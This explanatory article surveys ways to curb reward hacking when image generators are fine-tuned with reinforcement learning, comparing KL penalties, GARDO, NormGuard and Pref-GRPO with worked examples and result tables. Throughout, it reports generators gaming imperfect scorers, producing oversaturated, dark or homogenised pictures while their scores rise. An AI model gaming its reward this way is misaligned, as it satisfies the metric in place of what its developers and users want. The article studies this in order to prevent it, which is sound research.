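Suppose a generator can draw only two pictures for a prompt, a plain one that scores 0.5 and a glossy one that scores 0.6, and is equally likely to draw either at first. After training, the glossy picture is e^(0.1 / β) times as likely as the plain one.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy picture, before training | 50% | 50% |
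| Glossy picture, after training | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| KL | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Average score | 0.573 | 0.599 |

Training stops there because the penalty cancels the advantage of the higher score. With β at 0.1, the glossy picture scores 0.6 − 0.1 × log(0.731 / 0.5) = 0.562 after the penalty, and the plain one scores 0.5 − 0.1 × log(0.269 / 0.5) = 0.562.

This calculation doesn't depend on which picture people prefer, so the stronger penalty limits the shift toward the glossy one by the same amount whether that shift makes the output worse or better.

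The penalty holds back good pictures most when the generator rarely draws them. If the better picture starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and again scores 0.1 more, training with β at 0.1 raises that probability only to about 1 in 370. With β at 0.02, it reaches 13%.

### Training with and without the penalty

With the penalty, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95% and its text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. The Flow-GRPO paper reports little loss of picture quality. Without the penalty, quality or variety suffered, as when the generator trained on PickScore settled on one style. The paper also reports that the penalty was not equivalent to stopping the training early.

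The GARDO paper (He et al.) reports a similar comparison on the same generator. Both training runs in the table below lasted 2,000 steps and used GenEval as the reward, so the other columns are held-out measures.

| Version | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
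| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |

The penalty preserved variety and even let the held-out scores rise, but the generator learned less of the task, which may be the only reason it did less damage.

A second experiment, with a training method called DiffusionNFT, helps to separate the two explanations. With a penalty of 0.04, GenEval rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96, so some damage did appear with further training. But in a run without the penalty, HPSv3 was only 5.66 when GenEval reached 0.94. The penalty therefore seems to have done more than slow training, although a fairer comparison would use an unpenalised run at the same GenEval score of 0.90.

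### When the limit blocks real improvement

A tight penalty can also stop a generator from learning something useful. He et al. trained generators for 2,000 steps each to draw one to nine objects, then asked them for ten or eleven, which the starting version almost never managed.

| Version | Trained counting task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 1% |
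| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

Drawing the number of objects a user asked for is a real improvement, and the strictest penalty blocked most of it. The looser penalty barely hurt results on ten and eleven objects, but it still slowed progress on the task itself. More training would probably have narrowed these gaps, as it did with DiffusionNFT.

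### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, from December 2025, tries to avoid this cost by applying the KL penalty to only a few pictures. It has three parts:

- A gate looks for pictures that rank much higher on the training score than on two other scorers, the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward. At first it penalises the 10% of pictures with the largest gaps, and it adjusts that share during training.
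- A reset replaces the reference version with the current generator after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the KL grows past a threshold.
- A variety term multiplies each above-average picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in its group, measured with features from the DINOv3 image network.

For example, a picture might beat 90% of the batch on the training score but only 30% on the aesthetic scorer and 40% on ImageReward. The average of the last two is 35%, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the gate would probably select the picture for the penalty. If it beat 85% on the aesthetic scorer and 75% on ImageReward, the gap would be 0.10, and the gate would probably not select it.

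The variety term works mostly by discounting near-copies. An advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.36 if the nearest picture is 0.3 away, and 0.06 if it is 0.05 away. Below-average pictures keep their negative advantages, so the generator isn't rewarded for drawing something bad but unusual.

On the GenEval task, GARDO scored 0.95 after 2,000 steps, matching training without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score was 9.27, compared with 6.91 without a penalty and 9.70 for the starting version. Variety rose to 24.95. Without the variety term, HPSv3 was 8.61 and variety was 19.98, so that term provided a good part of the protection.

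He et al. also trained the larger FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. On this model, GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with its usual penalty and scored better on held-out rewards.

The paper has no human ratings. Two of its five held-out quality scorers, the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, also control the gate, and it measures variety with the same DINOv3 features that the variety term uses. The other three scorers, PickScore, HPSv3 and a CLIP score, are more independent, and on the GenEval task all three were higher with GARDO than without a penalty. If the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward reward a flaw as much as the training score does, the gate detects no disagreement and the picture isn't penalized.

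GARDO needs little extra computing because its two additional scorers are small. A training step took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so 2,000 steps would take around 27 hours.

### Limiting one kind of change

In practice, the KL penalty for a flow-matching generator is often the squared difference between its current velocities and the starting version's. Pan and colleagues object that this measures the total change without separating out the part that accompanies the artifacts. Their own method, NormGuard (June 2026), targets the longer velocities that they had linked to excess contrast. It adds

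penalty = λ × max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖²) / ‖v₀‖²)

where ‖v‖ is the length of the current velocity, ‖v₀‖ is the length of the starting version's velocity at the same point, and λ sets the strength.

A starting velocity of (3, 4) has a length of 5. Training could lengthen it to (3.3, 4.4) or turn it to (2.6, 4.3). Both changes have a squared difference of 0.25, so the KL penalty is the same for both. With λ at 1, NormGuard's penalty is 0.21 for the longer velocity but only 0.01 for the turned one. The generator can therefore change direction almost freely under NormGuard, and a change in direction may be what produces a different picture.

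Pan and colleagues tested seven combinations of generator, training method and reward. In all seven, two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, chose NormGuard's pictures more often than those from ordinary training. In one of the clearer cases, Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore, Qwen3.5 chose NormGuard's pictures 64% of the time and ordinary training's 35%. A detector of AI-generated images also rated NormGuard's pictures as more realistic in six of the seven combinations.

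The judges were not people, and their instructions favoured NormGuard somewhat. The judges had to choose the picture that looked more like a real photograph, and to watch for artificial sharpening, halos around edges and clipped highlights, which are the faults NormGuard is designed to reduce. The results are good evidence that it reduces those faults, but weaker evidence that people would like the pictures more.

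The paper also compares NormGuard with earlier stopping. This run trained a 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 on PickScore.

| Version | PickScore | Detector's realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 160 iterations | 0.898 | 0.259 |
| Ordinary training, 180 iterations | 0.901 | 0.252 |
| Ordinary training, 200 iterations | 0.905 | 0.240 |
| NormGuard, 200 iterations | 0.910 | 0.274 |

Without NormGuard, realism fell as PickScore rose. NormGuard did better on both measures, so stopping training without it at 160 iterations would not have matched it, although an even earlier checkpoint might have been more realistic.

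Adding NormGuard to a KL penalty also raised the realism score, from 0.256 to 0.329 at the stronger of two settings. Pan and colleagues don't report NormGuard's running time, but it should add little time to a run that already uses a KL penalty, because both need the starting version's velocity for every training example. They didn't test NormGuard with Flow-GRPO.

### Replacing scores with win rates

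Wang and colleagues proposed Pref-GRPO in August 2025 to address the way GRPO magnifies score differences. It limits the influence of a score instead of how far the generator moves. Each picture's reward is the share of its group that it beats.

Win rates do limit the effect of unusually high scores. If four pictures score 4, 4.1, 4.2 and 8, ordinary GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.73 and the other three negative advantages. With win rates, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, no matter how far ahead the last picture is.

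The experiments used FLUX.1-dev. Training on HPSv2 made the pictures severely oversaturated from about step 160, while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO instead used UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language judge that compares two pictures directly. Wang and colleagues also tested UnifiedReward's ordinary scores converted into win rates, which helps separate the effect of win rates from that of a different judge.

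| Reward | Match to prompt | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rate | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scored 5.8 points higher than ordinary training on UnifiedReward at matching the prompt, but win rates alone account for only 0.7 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from the new judge. Win rates may do more to reduce reward hacking, since the example pictures became much less dark once UnifiedReward's scores were converted to win rates.

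The three quality scores can't show whether limiting the generator's movement prevents the problem, because all three rated the HPSv2-trained generator above the original even though its pictures were oversaturated. The only human evaluation was a check of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that measured how well pictures matched their prompts. Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 items, none of which concerned picture quality.

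GARDO also tested how much the magnification matters by no longer dividing by the standard deviation. On the GenEval task without a KL penalty, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the starting version's 9.70, so magnification wasn't the main cause there. It could matter more with HPSv2, because HPSv2 often gives similar pictures nearly identical scores, while an object detector's scores tend to differ more.

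Comparing every pair raised the judging time per step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight pictures, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. That is practical for most training runs, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

### Prevention or delay

A KL penalty with a fixed reference can limit hacking, not just delay it, because beyond some point the penalty for exploiting the scorer further outweighs the added reward. In the example with β at 0.1, training for ten times as long would still leave the glossy picture at 73.1%, so the damage from the scorer's mistake is lasting but limited.

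GARDO's resets remove that stopping point, so the total movement has no cap. If training settled at its best outcome before each reset, the glossy picture's share would rise from 50% to 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% over the first three rounds. After five rounds it would reach 99.3%, the same as a single round with β at 0.02. Real training doesn't settle this completely between resets, so these figures are only illustrative.

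A longer run shows some sign of this. When He and colleagues trained with GARDO on text rendering, accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. These declines are small, and HPSv3 was still much higher than the 8.11 it reached after 600 steps without a penalty.

Limiting each update has the same weakness, because many small moves can add up to a large one. GRPO limits the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities, but Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the average ratio drifts below 1 during training. If the limits are 0.9 and 1.1 and the average is 0.95, a step's ratio can rise 16% above the average before reaching a limit but fall only 5% below it. *GRPO-Guard* (2026) corrects this by dividing every ratio by the average, which makes the limits even again but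 doesn't cap the total change.

Win rates don't show when to stop either. If a judge always prefers the more saturated of two pictures, that picture keeps winning, however garish both become.

NormGuard may stay effective for longer because the scorers seem to give little consistent reward for longer velocities. If avoiding them doesn't lower the generator's score, training won't push it to get around the penalty. Bright colours are harder to prevent under HPS, because that scorer probably does reward them.

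Another option is to change the reference. A method called DDRL, which Liu and colleagues describe in the same survey, keeps the generator close to a collection of existing pictures instead of its starting version. It also reverses the KL calculation:

KL = Σ P_data × log(P_data / P)

where P_data is a picture's probability in the collection. This helps to preserve variety. Suppose half the castles in the collection are by day and half by night. If the generator draws only 1% by day, the reversed KL is 1.61, and it grows without limit as that share approaches zero. The ordinary KL from an even split would be 0.64 and could never exceed 0.69, so a large enough reward could make it worth dropping the day scene completely.

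According to the survey, DDRL's developers used more than a million GPU hours and collected 10,000 human evaluations.
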